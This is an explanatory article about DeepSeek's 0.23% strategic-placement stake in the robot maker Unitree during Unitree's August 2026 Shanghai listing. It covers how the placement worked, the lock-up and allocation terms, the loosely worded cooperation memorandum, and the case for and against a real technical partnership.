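# DeepSeek's August 2026 stake in the robot maker Unitree

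## DeepSeek, Unitree and how a Chinese share offering admits strategic investors

In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI language models, bought about 0.23% of Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots. It paid 140.8 million yuan (about $20.8 million) for 933,399 shares when Unitree first sold stock to the public in Shanghai, and the two companies signed a memorandum on working together. Both have their headquarters in the eastern city of Hangzhou, and both were famous in China well before the deal, DeepSeek for a cheap and capable language model and Unitree for robots that dance and turn somersaults on television.

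People have read a lot into this small purchase. Some see the start of a technical partnership, in which DeepSeek's software would help Unitree's robots interpret their surroundings. Others see mainly a public endorsement, or a product of Chinese industrial policy and the way Chinese stock markets work. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the two companies and of the unusual channel through which DeepSeek got its shares, open only to certain kinds of investor.

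### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek became widely known around the start of 2025, when it released a model called R1, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). R1 had open weights, so anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Liang's declared aim is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He repeated this aim to investors several times in May 2026, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

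The V4 generation of models followed in April 2026, and a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, in September. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an October update of V4.1 Flash scored 45 on the intelligence index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which was then ten days old. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, inexpensive models, so the score shows that DeepSeek is competitive among cheap, fast models but doesn't show how it compares with the strongest American ones.

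Liang controls DeepSeek almost completely, so a decision by the company to buy shares in a robot maker is in practice his decision. *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？* (宋, 2026) reports that he held 31.0078% of DeepSeek directly and controlled another 68.7129% through two partnerships, for a total of 99.7207%. The figures come from the verification report in which CITIC Securities, the investment bank that sponsored Unitree's offering, checked that each strategic investor qualified. Liang's economic stake is smaller because one of the partnerships holds the money of outside investors, who share in the company's value while Liang, as manager, decides how the partnership votes. Huxiu puts his economic stake after the first funding round at more than 75%.

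DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and lost about 715 million yuan, the technology news site The Information reported in August. Most of the income comes from businesses and developers who pay to use the models through a programming interface. By September annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, and Liang told investors that higher prices had not driven customers away, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so when sales are climbing it is much higher than the money actually received. In mid-July The Information had put it at more than $400 million, or over 220 million yuan a month. That is consistent with 475 million yuan for seven months only if nearly all the sales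 came at the end.

For its first three years DeepSeek took no outside money and was funded by High-Flyer. Liang changed his mind in the spring of 2026 for two reasons. Rivals were hiring away his researchers, and share options did little to keep staff while no investor had set a price on them. The V4 technical report lists nearly 300 authors, ten of whom had already left. The company also wanted its own data centres. In June it closed a first round of about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. According to Huxiu, most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and agree not to sell for five years. Only the state's national AI investment fund received its own shares and votes.

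DeepSeek was in talks for a second funding round when its Unitree purchase became public. Dina (2026) reported on 6 August, in *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*, that the company was seeking close to $8 billion at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). It had not yet raised any of the money. DeepSeek had paused the talks in July, after remarks Liang made to investors leaked, and had only just resumed them.

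The round closed at about twice the size. Bloomberg reported its completion on 22 October, and a week later TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* gave the total as 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, 27% of it state capital. The valuation before the new money was still 500 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported on 20 November that company registration records show a new investment partnership with 17.3% of DeepSeek and imply a value of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), including the new money. A 17.3% share of that value is about 106 billion yuan, close to the press total. DeepSeek has not published an amount. The largest contributors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, with about 9.6% of the round each.

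Most of the money will probably go into computing. DeepSeek plans a very large data centre in Inner Mongolia, and according to TMTPost it spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, more than twenty times its revenue in the same period. DeepSeek is also preparing its own listing in Shanghai, on the same board as Unitree, and could file as early as the end of 2026.

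### Unitree

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in August 2016 and still runs it. The company began with four-legged robots roughly the size and shape of dogs, and released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. A smaller and more popular humanoid, the G1, came a year later. Unitree designs most of the important parts itself, including motors, gearboxes and sensors.

Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the prospectus for the offering, reports revenue of 159 million yuan in 2023, 393 million in 2024 and 1,699 million in 2025. Humanoids account for much of the growth. Their share of sales from the main business rose from under 2% in 2023 to 52% in 2025. The share from four-legged robots fell from 76% to 42%, although their sales rose nearly sixfold. Components make up most of the rest.

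Estimates of how many humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 varied so much that the company issued a correction. In January Unitree (2026) stated that it had delivered more than 5,500 to end customers in 2025 and built more than 6,500, not counting wheeled models. Humanoid sales of 868 million yuan therefore imply an average of at most about 158,000 yuan (about $23,000) per robot. Unitree also sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025.

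Most buyers use Unitree's robots for research, teaching or performances. Universities, research institutes and technology companies test their own software on them. Other robots work in customer service, and the four-legged models also inspect industrial sites and help fire crews. Customers outside mainland China provided 44% of sales in 2025. Very little of the robots' work is the factory and household labor that people usually imagine humanoids doing in the future, and Unitree concedes in its prospectus that consumers do not yet have a pressing need for a humanoid outside particular settings.

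Unitree's revenue growth slowed to 68% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, from 333% for 2025 as a whole, and its profit before one-off items fell by more than half. Unitree attributes the fall in profit to heavier spending on research and publicity, including its appearance on the state broadcaster's Spring Festival gala, one of the most watched programmes in China. It also warns that short-term demand, such as from robot rental, may be fading.

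Wang's control of Unitree is nearly as firm as Liang's of DeepSeek, though it works differently. Press accounts of his stake disagree, partly because they confuse shares with votes. According to the prospectus, before the offering he owned 23.82% of the shares directly and controlled 34.76% including the staff shareholding vehicle. Some of his shares carry extra votes, which gave him 68.78% of the votes. The new shares dilute that to no more than 65.31%. He can still pass any ordinary resolution alone, and no outside shareholder with a fraction of one per cent could realistically influence the company by voting.

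### Motion control and the robot model

A robot like the G1 needs two kinds of software, and much of the argument about the deal depends on how they differ.

Motion control keeps a robot upright and moves its joints. It reads the sensors many times a second, compares the body's position with the intended one and corrects the motors, which stops the robot falling over if somebody shoves it. A robot model interprets a scene and an instruction and selects what to do. If someone asks a humanoid to fetch a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot model has to find the mug, detect that it is behind a kettle and plan to move the kettle first. Motion control then has to get the arm there without tipping the robot over. Chinese writers call motion control the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement, and the robot model the "brain".

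A robot can be good at moving without being good at understanding its surroundings or planning a task. Early in 2026 two dozen G1s performed a high-speed martial-arts routine with vaults and flips, which takes very difficult motion control. But a routine is fixed in advance, and a robot can perform one without understanding what a table is for. 宋 makes the same point about Unitree, which spent its first ten years mainly on movement, arguing that running, jumping and balancing do not amount to understanding a place or breaking a task into steps. Unitree agrees in substance. Its robots ship with its own motion control, and the G1 and some others also carry a language model, but the company reports in its prospectus that it has not yet put its own general robot model into products on any scale. It has been testing one at its own factory and other sites.

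### How the offering divided its shares

Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It sold 40,446,434 new shares, exactly a tenth of its total after the offering, and existing shareholders sold none. Chinese offerings of this kind have three groups of buyers, who all pay the same price but are allocated shares in different ways. Unitree (2026) announced the following division of shares among them on 7 August.

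| Buyers | Shares | Part of offering | Lock-up after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 8,089,286 | 20% | 12 months or more for most |
| Institutions | 25,886,148 | 64% | 6 months on a tenth of each allotment |
| Retail investors | 6,471,000 | 16% | None |

The share price was based on bids from institutions. To take part, a fund manager or insurer had to register, pass checks by the sponsor, already hold a substantial amount of Shanghai-listed stock and submit its own written valuation before bidding. On 5 August, 367 institutions bid between 15.20 and 154.88 yuan a share. CITIC Securities removed the invalid bids and then roughly the highest 3%, a rule that discourages bidders from naming inflated prices to secure an allotment. It calculated the median and average of the remaining bids, both for all bidders and for long-term investors such as public funds and pensions.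 The lowest of those four figures was 152.15 yuan, and Unitree and CITIC set the price just below that, at 150.80 yuan.

Retail investors played no part in setting the price. They applied through the exchange on 10 August, and a lottery the next day determined who got shares. Unitree and the bank could still move shares between the institutional and retail portions at that stage, depending on demand.

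Strategic investors sign agreements with the company beforehand, promise to accept whatever price emerges and may not bid in the other two portions. Unitree's strategic investors had to pay by 5 August, the day before anyone knew the price. In exchange they could count on a substantial allotment. This was valuable because institutions with valid bids asked for 2,618 times as many shares as their portion contained, so most could expect only a tiny fraction of what they requested. The drawback for strategic investors is that they cannot sell during the lock-up, whatever happens to the stock.

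Not everyone may come in this way. In the arrangements it published on 31 July, Unitree (2026) named these kinds of strategic investor:

- an investment arm of the sponsor
- funds for the company's own executives and key staff
- large companies, or their subsidiaries, that have a strategic partnership with the issuer or a shared wish for long-term cooperation
- large insurers and national investment funds that intend to hold for the long term

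The exchange requires the sponsor's arm to buy shares so that the bank vouching for a company has its own money at risk. The required purchase falls from 5% of a small offering to 2% of one above 5 billion yuan. Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan, so CITIC's arm had to buy about 809,000 shares, worth some 122 million yuan, and keep them for two years. The staff funds could spend up to 271.5 million yuan. If they spent all of it, about 5.5 million shares remained for outside companies, insurers and state funds together.

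DeepSeek is neither an insurer nor a national fund, so the only listed route it could use was the one for business partners. That route requires a partnership or at least a declared intention to form one. Some document about cooperation was therefore close to a condition of getting the shares. The memorandum may still reflect real plans, but its existence is weaker evidence of a joint project than it would be if the two companies had signed it with no shares at stake.

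Before the sale, the sponsor and a law firm must check how the company chose its strategic investors, whether each one is eligible, and whether the arrangement breaks Article 42 of the exchange's rules. That article is aimed at side deals. For example, nobody may promise to compensate an investor if the share price falls, or buy on behalf of somebody else. The company and the investors also give written undertakings, and the findings are published the day before subscriptions open. The sponsor does not have to judge whether the planned cooperation is technically sensible or check later whether it happened.

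CITIC Securities had financial ties to both companies. Its affiliates owned 4.49% of Unitree before the offering. By early October, DeepSeek had hired the bank to prepare its own listing, according to a Reuters report cited by China Money Network. A CITIC entity also supplied about 7.7% of DeepSeek's second funding round, according to registration records cited by Yicai Global. Such ties are ordinary in Chinese finance and are not evidence of a faulty check, but they are a reason to trust the verification report more on facts such as ownership than on how promising the partnership is.

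## The shares DeepSeek bought and what the two companies agreed

DeepSeek bought 933,399 new Unitree shares at the offer price of 150.80 yuan, for a total of 140,756,569.20 yuan. Unitree gave these terms in its issuance announcement of 7 August 2026. DeepSeek promised not to sell for 36 months from the day of listing, so it must hold the shares until at least August 2029. After that, the usual exchange and regulatory rules on reducing a shareholding apply.

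The buyer was DeepSeek's main operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research. DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (2026) stresses that neither Liang Wenfeng nor a fund associated with him made the purchase. DeepSeek therefore bears any gain or loss, and the outside investors who have since put money into it share in the result. The money went to Unitree, not to an earlier shareholder.

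### How large the stake is

DeepSeek owns 0.23% of Unitree's 404,464,340 shares. Much of the confusion about the size of the stake comes from the figure of 2.31%, which is DeepSeek's portion of the 40,446,434 shares in the whole offering. The offering was a tenth of all the shares outstanding afterwards, a proportion that China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) also gives. DeepSeek's purchase was 11.54% of the 8,089,286 shares in the strategic placement, which made up a fifth of the offering.

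On the evening of the disclosure, Baptista (2026) wrongly reported for Reuters that DeepSeek's shares were 2.31% of those allocated through the strategic placement. They were 2.31% of the entire offering of about 40.4 million shares. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, republished the Reuters text with the mistake, and 鞭牛士Bianews' *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026) repeated it in Chinese the next morning. Other Chinese reports were correct from the start, including The Paper's *DeepSeek、腾讯，获宇树科技战略配售* (2026), also published on the evening of 6 August.

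The mistake makes DeepSeek look like a minor participant in the placement, when it was one of the largest. Taking 2.31% to be DeepSeek's share of Unitree is a worse mistake, which overstates the holding tenfold. 宋 warned against that reading on 7 August.

DeepSeek's 0.23% of the shares gives it roughly 0.12% of the votes, because Wang Xingxing has extra votes. All holders other than Wang together have about 69% of the shares but about 35% of the votes.

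The price was high relative to Unitree's earnings. It valued the company at 60.99 billion yuan, about 219 times its 2025 net profit, or 103 times excluding one-off items. The average for listed makers of general equipment, Unitree's official industry category, was 38.56 times. DeepSeek paid 140.8 million yuan for a holding whose share of Unitree's 2025 net profit would have been about 640,000 yuan.

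Unitree's price looks a little less high when compared with those of other robot makers. UBTech and Dobot, the two Hong Kong-listed companies that Unitree chose as its closest peers, were both making losses, so the announcement compares them on sales. Unitree's price was 35.89 times its 2025 revenue, while theirs averaged 19.74 times. On either comparison, buyers were paying for profits they expected Unitree to make later.

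### The other investors in the placement

Unitree divided the strategic placement as follows. The National Social Security Fund, a state pension reserve, invested through three portfolios, which the table combines.

| Investor | Shares | Million yuan | Lock-up from listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree staff plan 1 | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | 12 months |
| National Social Security Fund | 933,402 | 140.8 | 12 months |
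| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | 36 months |
| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Southern Power Grid's finance arm | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent) | 903,290 | 136.2 | At least 12 months, depending on an earlier purchase |
| CITIC Securities' investment arm | 808,928 | 122.0 | 24 months |
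| Unitree staff plan 2 | 444,297 | 67.0 | 36 months |

DeepSeek received more shares than any other company that came in as a business partner, though the margin was only 30,109 shares, worth about 4.5 million yuan. The difference seems to come from a higher ceiling on its subscription, which was 155 million yuan according to 鞭牛士Bianews. The staff plans received all the shares they had budgeted for and CITIC's arm received its compulsory 2% of the offering, which left 5,479,961 shares for everyone else. If the pension fund had the same ceiling as DeepSeek and the other four companies each had one of 150 million yuan, dividing those shares in proportion to the ceilings gives 933,399 to DeepSeek and 903,290 to each of the four companies, exactly the published numbers. Rounding leaves three shares over, and the pension fund received three more than DeepSeek.

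The other investors' ceilings are inferred, but the fit is hard to explain otherwise. If they are right, DeepSeek offered 5 million yuan more than Tencent or the state companies did, and every investor outside Unitree and its bank got about 91% of what it had offered. If DeepSeek had paid its full 155 million yuan by the 5 August deadline, it was due a refund of about 14.2 million. Nothing in the allotment suggests that Unitree favored DeepSeek over the other investors.

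DeepSeek differs from the other investors mainly in its lock-up. The pension fund and the three state companies may sell their shares after a year, and CITIC's arm may sell after two.

Tencent's terms are more complicated because another of its companies, Tencent Technology (Shanghai), already owned Unitree shares. Tencent can't sell its new shares until 36 months after that company first bought in or 12 months after the listing, whichever is later. If the first purchase came a year before the listing, for example, Tencent would have to wait 24 months after the listing, or 12 months if the purchase came two or more years before. Since the 36 months began before the offering, Tencent should be free to sell earlier than DeepSeek.

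Besides DeepSeek, only staff plan 2 accepted a lock-up of three years from listing. Its twelve members are Unitree executives and core staff, according to The Paper. The larger staff plan, which has 159 members, all core employees, has a one-year lock-up. The other outside companies accepted much shorter lock-ups than DeepSeek did.

### Whether DeepSeek volunteered the three years

宋 writes that DeepSeek chose the 36-month holding period on its own initiative, and treats this as a sign that Liang was not after a quick profit. He gives no source for the claim. The issuance announcement records that DeepSeek "promised" to hold its shares for 36 months, but Unitree uses the same verb for the staff plans and for the investors with 12-month periods, so the wording doesn't show who proposed the period.

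The list of investors shows that DeepSeek's category did not require a three-year lock-up. Unitree admitted DeepSeek, Kunlun Capital, the Southern Power Grid company and Tianyi Capital as business partners, and the other three got 12-month lock-ups. Perhaps DeepSeek offered the longer period to show that it was serious. Unitree or CITIC may equally have asked for it, since a famous new shareholder that sold out after a year would embarrass a newly listed company.

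Some circumstantial evidence supports Song's version. Liang had just made most outside investors in DeepSeek's own first funding round agree not to sell for five years, which suggests he wants shareholders to stay for a long time, though that is a guess about his motives. DeepSeek accepted a lock-up three times as long as those of comparable investors, but the public record does not show whose idea it was.

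The lock-up requires DeepSeek to keep some shares, but not to do any joint work with Unitree, so 鞭牛士Bianews reads too much into it when it calls the stake a three-year commitment to the cooperation.

### What Unitree wanted from its investors

In the same announcement, Unitree gave its criteria for choosing large companies for the placement. It looked for businesses that would buy its robots, could do serious research with Unitree, or could lower the cost of reaching new customers.

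Customers and potential customers were supposed to test, adopt or buy Unitree's products ahead of others' where conditions were comparable, so that trials would lead to large orders. If the investor was only a subsidiary of a customer, it had to use its connections within the group to bring in business. Established industrial companies could also help Unitree sell by giving it access to their sites and customer networks. The oil, electricity and telecommunications companies fit these descriptions well because they run a lot of equipment that needs inspecting, and Unitree already sells four-legged robots for that work.

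DeepSeek fits the research criterion. Unitree wrote that if it brought in a leading company in large AI models, the two could focus on technology and products that combine such models with embodied AI. The work would aim to help robots understand complicated scenes and generalize to objects and places that did not appear in their training. Unitree also hoped the two companies would advance artificial general intelligence together, which is Liang's declared goal.

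This passage closely fits DeepSeek, although Tencent also develops large models and could have qualified. The document containing the criteria also names the chosen investors, so it is hard to know how far the criteria guided the choice and how far Unitree wrote them to suit companies it had already picked. Unitree also worded the criteria loosely, describing what a partner of this type "can" work on without setting a minimum amount of research.

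To meet the formal eligibility test, Unitree stated that DeepSeek had important resources in the same industry or supply chain and could make Unitree more competitive, according to 每日经济新闻's *王兴兴回应DeepSeek参与宇树科技IPO战略配售* (2026). This is a judgment about DeepSeek's potential and would hold even if the two companies had not begun any project.

### The cooperation memorandum

The cooperation memorandum contains the two companies' more specific intentions. Its main terms became public through CITIC Securities' verification report, press accounts of the filing and Wang's answers to investors. Reviews of strategic investors normally describe such agreements, as the law firm DeHeng did in its 2022 opinion on the offering of CloudWalk, another Chinese AI company.

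Wang described the memorandum at Unitree's online roadshow, a question-and-answer session for investors on the afternoon of 7 August. 第一财经's *宇树科技王兴兴：公司与DeepSeek将在AGI、高性能通用机器人、AI大模型三方面开展重点合作* (2026) reports the fields of cooperation he listed:

- joint research and development directed at artificial general intelligence
- "deep cooperation" on high-performance general-purpose robots
- "deep cooperation" on large AI models

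These headings cover nearly everything the two companies do. They could equally describe a jointly trained robot model or an arrangement in which DeepSeek buys a few robots for its laboratory and Unitree uses DeepSeek's language model in its products.

Zhidongxi's *DeepSeek悄悄投了一家机器人新公司* (2026) describes a purchasing clause under which DeepSeek will give priority to Unitree's general-purpose robots and related technology, and Unitree will do the same for DeepSeek's model-training services and related technology, in both cases "under equal conditions". Baptista reported the mutual preference without that qualifier, which made it sound much stronger.

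The qualifier means the preference applies only when competing offers are otherwise equal. If Unitree wants help training a robot model, and DeepSeek and a rival offer the same quality of work at the same price, Unitree should choose DeepSeek. If the rival is a tenth cheaper or has more experience with robots, Unitree can choose the rival. Two offers for complicated technical work are almost never identical, so either company could usually find a reason to choose another supplier. The clause doesn't require either company to buy anything or to work exclusively with the other.

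Unitree's criteria for investors who were also customers contain nearly the same wording, giving Unitree's products priority where conditions are comparable. The wording in the memorandum may therefore come more from how the offering was drafted than from any special bargain with DeepSeek.

Training a model for another company, or helping it do so, differs from DeepSeek's usual business of selling access to finished models and needs far more contact between the engineers on both sides. If Unitree bought such services from DeepSeek, the relationship would be much closer than if it only connected a robot to DeepSeek's existing language model.

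### Wang's account of DeepSeek's help

According to 每日经济新闻, Wang said in another answer at the roadshow that DeepSeek would offer commercially competitive proposals for cooperation, including technical support with model architecture, building computing clusters and running data centres.

Model architecture is the design of the learned system, including how it is divided into parts and how information passes between them. A computing cluster is a large group of processors linked so they can train one model together. Both would help a company that plans to train large robot models.

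But Wang said the offered support would depend on need and on how the business developed, and he added "if any" after mentioning data-centre operation. He also called the proposals commercial, which implies that Unitree would pay for the help and could turn it down.

The executives answered investors' questions in writing (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*), so Wang's remarks were not off the cuff. 宋 reports that the verification report lists the same areas of possible support, namely model architecture, computing clusters and data-centre operation. Wang's answer therefore confirms the filing but adds little to it, and should not count as a second, independent sign that work is under way.

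All of this support is for training large models in general, and a company building a chatbot or a drug-design system would want much the same help. The robot-specific aims, such as understanding a complicated scene, appear in Unitree's criteria for investors, and nobody has explained publicly how DeepSeek's engineers would pursue them.

DeepSeek's record is also uneven across the three areas. It has designed and trained well-known models, but in August it was still building up its data-centre staff. 宋 observed that its job advertisements had recently widened from taking delivery of data-centre capacity to include designing and running the facilities, but cautioned that this did not prove DeepSeek had already built its own computing centre.

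### What the public documents leave out

According to 宋, no public document gives DeepSeek a seat on Unitree's board or any other role in running the company. Neither Unitree nor Wang was among DeepSeek's disclosed shareholders when the deal became public.

宋 found that the agreement on technical cooperation was a framework with no named project, purchase order or timetable. Baptista's opening statement that the companies had agreed to jointly develop AI models for humanoids fairly summarizes their stated intention, but it should not be taken to mean that they had already chosen a particular model and divided up the work. 宋 thinks the placement alone does not establish that DeepSeek will take a direct part in developing Unitree's robot model. 鞭牛士Bianews describes a procurement agreement, which is misleading because the terms include only a conditional preference, with no quantities or prices.

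DeepSeek and Unitree may have agreed on more than they disclosed, since companies often keep commercial details private. But an unpublished plan cannot support the confident accounts of the partnership that appeared in August.

Those accounts go furthest on data. Robots record what their cameras saw, how their joints moved and whether an action succeeded. Developers of robot models badly need such recordings because they can't get them from the internet the way they can get text. Access to Unitree's recordings would be an obvious reason for DeepSeek to want a partnership. Baptista wrote only that the partnership "could" provide DeepSeek with robots and physical-world data, but 鞭牛士Bianews described an exchange in which Unitree supplies robots and the data they generate and gets priority use of DeepSeek's training services in return.

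The published terms contain no such exchange. 宋 states that the public documents do not show Unitree giving DeepSeek access to its robots' operating data, and that DeepSeek's acquisition of this data should not be treated as an established fact. 鞭牛士Bianews also misdescribes the priority. In the memorandum, Unitree promises to favor DeepSeek as a supplier, which does not give Unitree priority access to DeepSeek's services.

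DeepSeek could still collect its own physical-world data without owning Unitree shares or having any special right to Unitree's data. It could buy some robots, have people steer them remotely through tasks and record the results, as any university with a G1 can. It would have to pay for the robots, the operators and the time.

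## The view that each company needs what the other has

The case for a technical partnership is that Unitree builds agile robots but lacks an AI model that would let them work in unfamiliar places, while DeepSeek knows how to train large models but makes no robots. Baptista reported that the companies said they would combine DeepSeek's expertise in AI models with Unitree's in mechanical engineering, motion control and embodied AI. 宋 made the fullest argument for this view a day later, though with reservations.

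Unitree's half of the argument is much better documented than DeepSeek's, because Unitree had to describe its weaknesses and spending plans to investors.

### What Unitree lacks

Unitree lists its robot model, which it has yet to use at scale, among the main risks in its prospectus. It says such models are still being developed and tested worldwide, and calls a good one an important precondition for wider use of robots in factories, services and homes. It warns that large-scale use of general-purpose robots will remain uncertain unless Unitree or the rest of the industry makes significant progress.

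Unitree's past spending supports this risk warning, although companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Unitree spent 50 million yuan on research and development in 2023, 70 million in 2024 and 145 million in 2025. It began spending more on robot models only in 2024, and they still made up a fairly small part of the total. It had not yet collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale. Unitree says this was because nobody knew which technical approach would win.

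From the second half of 2025, Unitree released two of its own AI models for robots. One is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The other uses a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, to help choose the robot's actions. But Unitree had only 184 research and development employees at the end of 2025, fewer people than DeepSeek's V4 report lists as authors, and they covered everything from motors to software.

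Unitree's CEO, Wang Xingxing, has acknowledged that its software still has far to go. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, he told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the company's robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. He said this inability to adapt was holding the industry back from a "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough comparable to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). For Wang, that moment will come when people can put a robot in an unfamiliar place or home and have it handle about 80% of tasks through spoken or written instructions alone.

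Wang expects this to take two to three years at the fastest, and five or even ten at the slowest. A year earlier, at the same conference, he had given five years as the outer limit, so his latest date has moved from 2030 to 2036. His fastest estimate still falls in 2028 or 2029, so the change reflects greater uncertainty more than pessimism. A founder who expects to wait this long has good reason to look for help with the software.

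Better AI would not remove every obstacle. Unitree also mentions hands that are not yet precise and durable enough, and batteries and onboard computers that are unproven in large-scale use. A robot with an excellent AI model could still fail at housework because its fingers wear out, and DeepSeek has no obvious way to help with that.

### What the offering money will buy

Unitree planned to spend 4.20 billion yuan of the proceeds on four projects. It budgeted 2.02 billion for robot models and related software, 1.11 billion for robot bodies, 624 million for a manufacturing base and 445 million for new products. The two largest budgets break down as follows, in millions of yuan.

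| Cost | Models and related software | Robot bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0 | 655.1 |
| Equipment | 402.1 | 110.0 |
| Research staff | 721.4 | 184.6 |
| Other research costs | 899.0 | 160.0 |
| Total | 2,022.5 | 1,109.7 |

Unitree is turning to software more strongly than the usual comparison of its budgets suggests. It has budgeted 2.02 billion yuan for models and 1.11 billion for robot bodies, but more than half of the body budget pays for a research centre that the model and new-product teams will share. Excluding the centre, Unitree plans to spend more than four times as much on models and software as on bodies. The model project will average about 674 million yuan a year over three years. Unitree's entire research and development budget in 2025 was less than a quarter of that.

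The 2.02 billion covers motion control as well as the robot model, and Unitree gives no split between the two. The equipment includes systems for training large models, collecting data and simulating robots. The staff budget pays for twelve kinds of specialist, such as AI algorithm engineers and experts in robot vision. "Other research costs" include materials, technical services and rented computing power, which Unitree doesn't break down either. Unitree wants to use all this to build a dataset of robots doing many different tasks in the real world, and the facilities to train models on it.

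Unitree published this plan before DeepSeek appeared among its investors, so the budget is evidence of what Unitree needs and can pay for, but not of a project with DeepSeek. The budget would make just as much sense if Unitree did all the work itself or hired another AI company.

### Why training skill matters more than a chatbot

Unitree hardly needs an investor to get a language model for its robots. Its G1 robot already has one, which Unitree describes as relatively mature. Such a model can help a robot hold a conversation or break a request into steps. If a better one comes out, Unitree can switch to it, as any software company can.

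Building a robot model is a much bigger job. Engineers have to choose a design, try it at small scale and prepare a large set of recordings. Then they have to run the training on many processors at once, keep those processors supplied with data, and make sure one broken machine doesn't ruin days of work. A wrong choice can waste a lot of expensive computing time. People learn much of this by doing it, and few at a robot company have had the chance.

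Song therefore argues that DeepSeek's experience in model design, training and large-scale engineering would help Unitree more than a connection to its language model would. This is the most convincing part of the case for the partnership, because it doesn't require DeepSeek to have special knowledge of robots and it fits the kinds of support that Wang listed at the roadshow.

DeepSeek's particular strength is getting a lot out of limited computing power. Liang Wenfeng told investors that efficiency lets the company train larger models on the same processors, according to a transcript that circulated in July. He also described reducing DeepSeek's dependence on the American chipmaker Nvidia by using TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to write software for different brands of processor. He put the loss of speed at 1% to 2%. Unitree buys about a fifth of its materials from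 abroad through Chinese agents and warns that tighter American export controls could disrupt its supplies. If it had to train models on Chinese chips, DeepSeek's experience could save it time.

DeepSeek's hiring for data centres is weaker support for this view. 宋 sees it as a direct match for Unitree's needs. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own computing clusters, so it probably has useful advice on those, but building clusters is different from designing and running the buildings that house them, with their power supply and cooling. DeepSeek was still recruiting people for that work.

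Unitree may not need much help with buildings. Its model project has no budget for premises beyond the shared research centre, and it plans to rent at least some of its computing power. DeepSeek is unlikely to be the supplier, since it is short of processors itself and giving advice would cost it much less than providing machines. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and that he would buy as many more as he could get at a reasonable price.

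DeepSeek cannot easily supply the data either. Liang told investors that data makes up almost half of a model and that about half of his core researchers work on labeling it. But their experience is with data for language models, so Unitree will have to produce the robot recordings itself or pay someone else to. It would make sense for Unitree to collect the data and DeepSeek to advise on the training, but the companies have not announced any division of labor.

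### What Liang has said about robots

Most explanations of why DeepSeek would want a robot company start from Liang's declared aim of artificial general intelligence. 宋 argues that a model confined to text and images will not reach that goal, because it must eventually understand movement, space and physical cause and effect. A robot gives a model the most direct way to act on the world and get feedback. A language model may have read thousands of descriptions of a glass falling off a table, but a robot that nudges the glass can compare its prediction with what happened and push more gently next time.

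This argument is common in discussions of Chinese AI. In *Embodied Intelligence*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Forrest and Caravello discuss embodied AI as one of China's possible routes to general intelligence. But it is 宋 who uses the argument to explain the deal, and Liang's own remarks suggest a different explanation.

The remarks come from a four-hour online meeting with investors before the Unitree purchase. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* describes its source as a document "claiming to be" a transcript, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) and other news reports relied on the same text. DeepSeek paused its funding talks after the leak, which suggests that the remarks are broadly genuine. The wording is garbled in places,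 so single phrases are weak evidence, but Liang discusses robots several times and his position is consistent.

In the transcript, Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase, with robots as the last step. Models first learned to reason step by step and are now learning to carry out longer tasks as agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as a new employee does. After that, models would be able to develop their own successors. Embodied AI would follow, with robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

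He explained this order to the investors by saying that building embodied AI first would be exhausting, whereas a model that could improve itself would do most of the work for DeepSeek. He gave no dates and said that nobody had yet found a good method for continual learning.

Liang also said that DeepSeek would not work on world models for now, because they had little to do with raising the upper limit of intelligence at this stage. He thought even images and sound were unnecessary for the central research problem, although DeepSeek was adding them to its models because users need them. These views are hard to reconcile with the idea that he bought into Unitree because DeepSeek's models urgently need physical experience.

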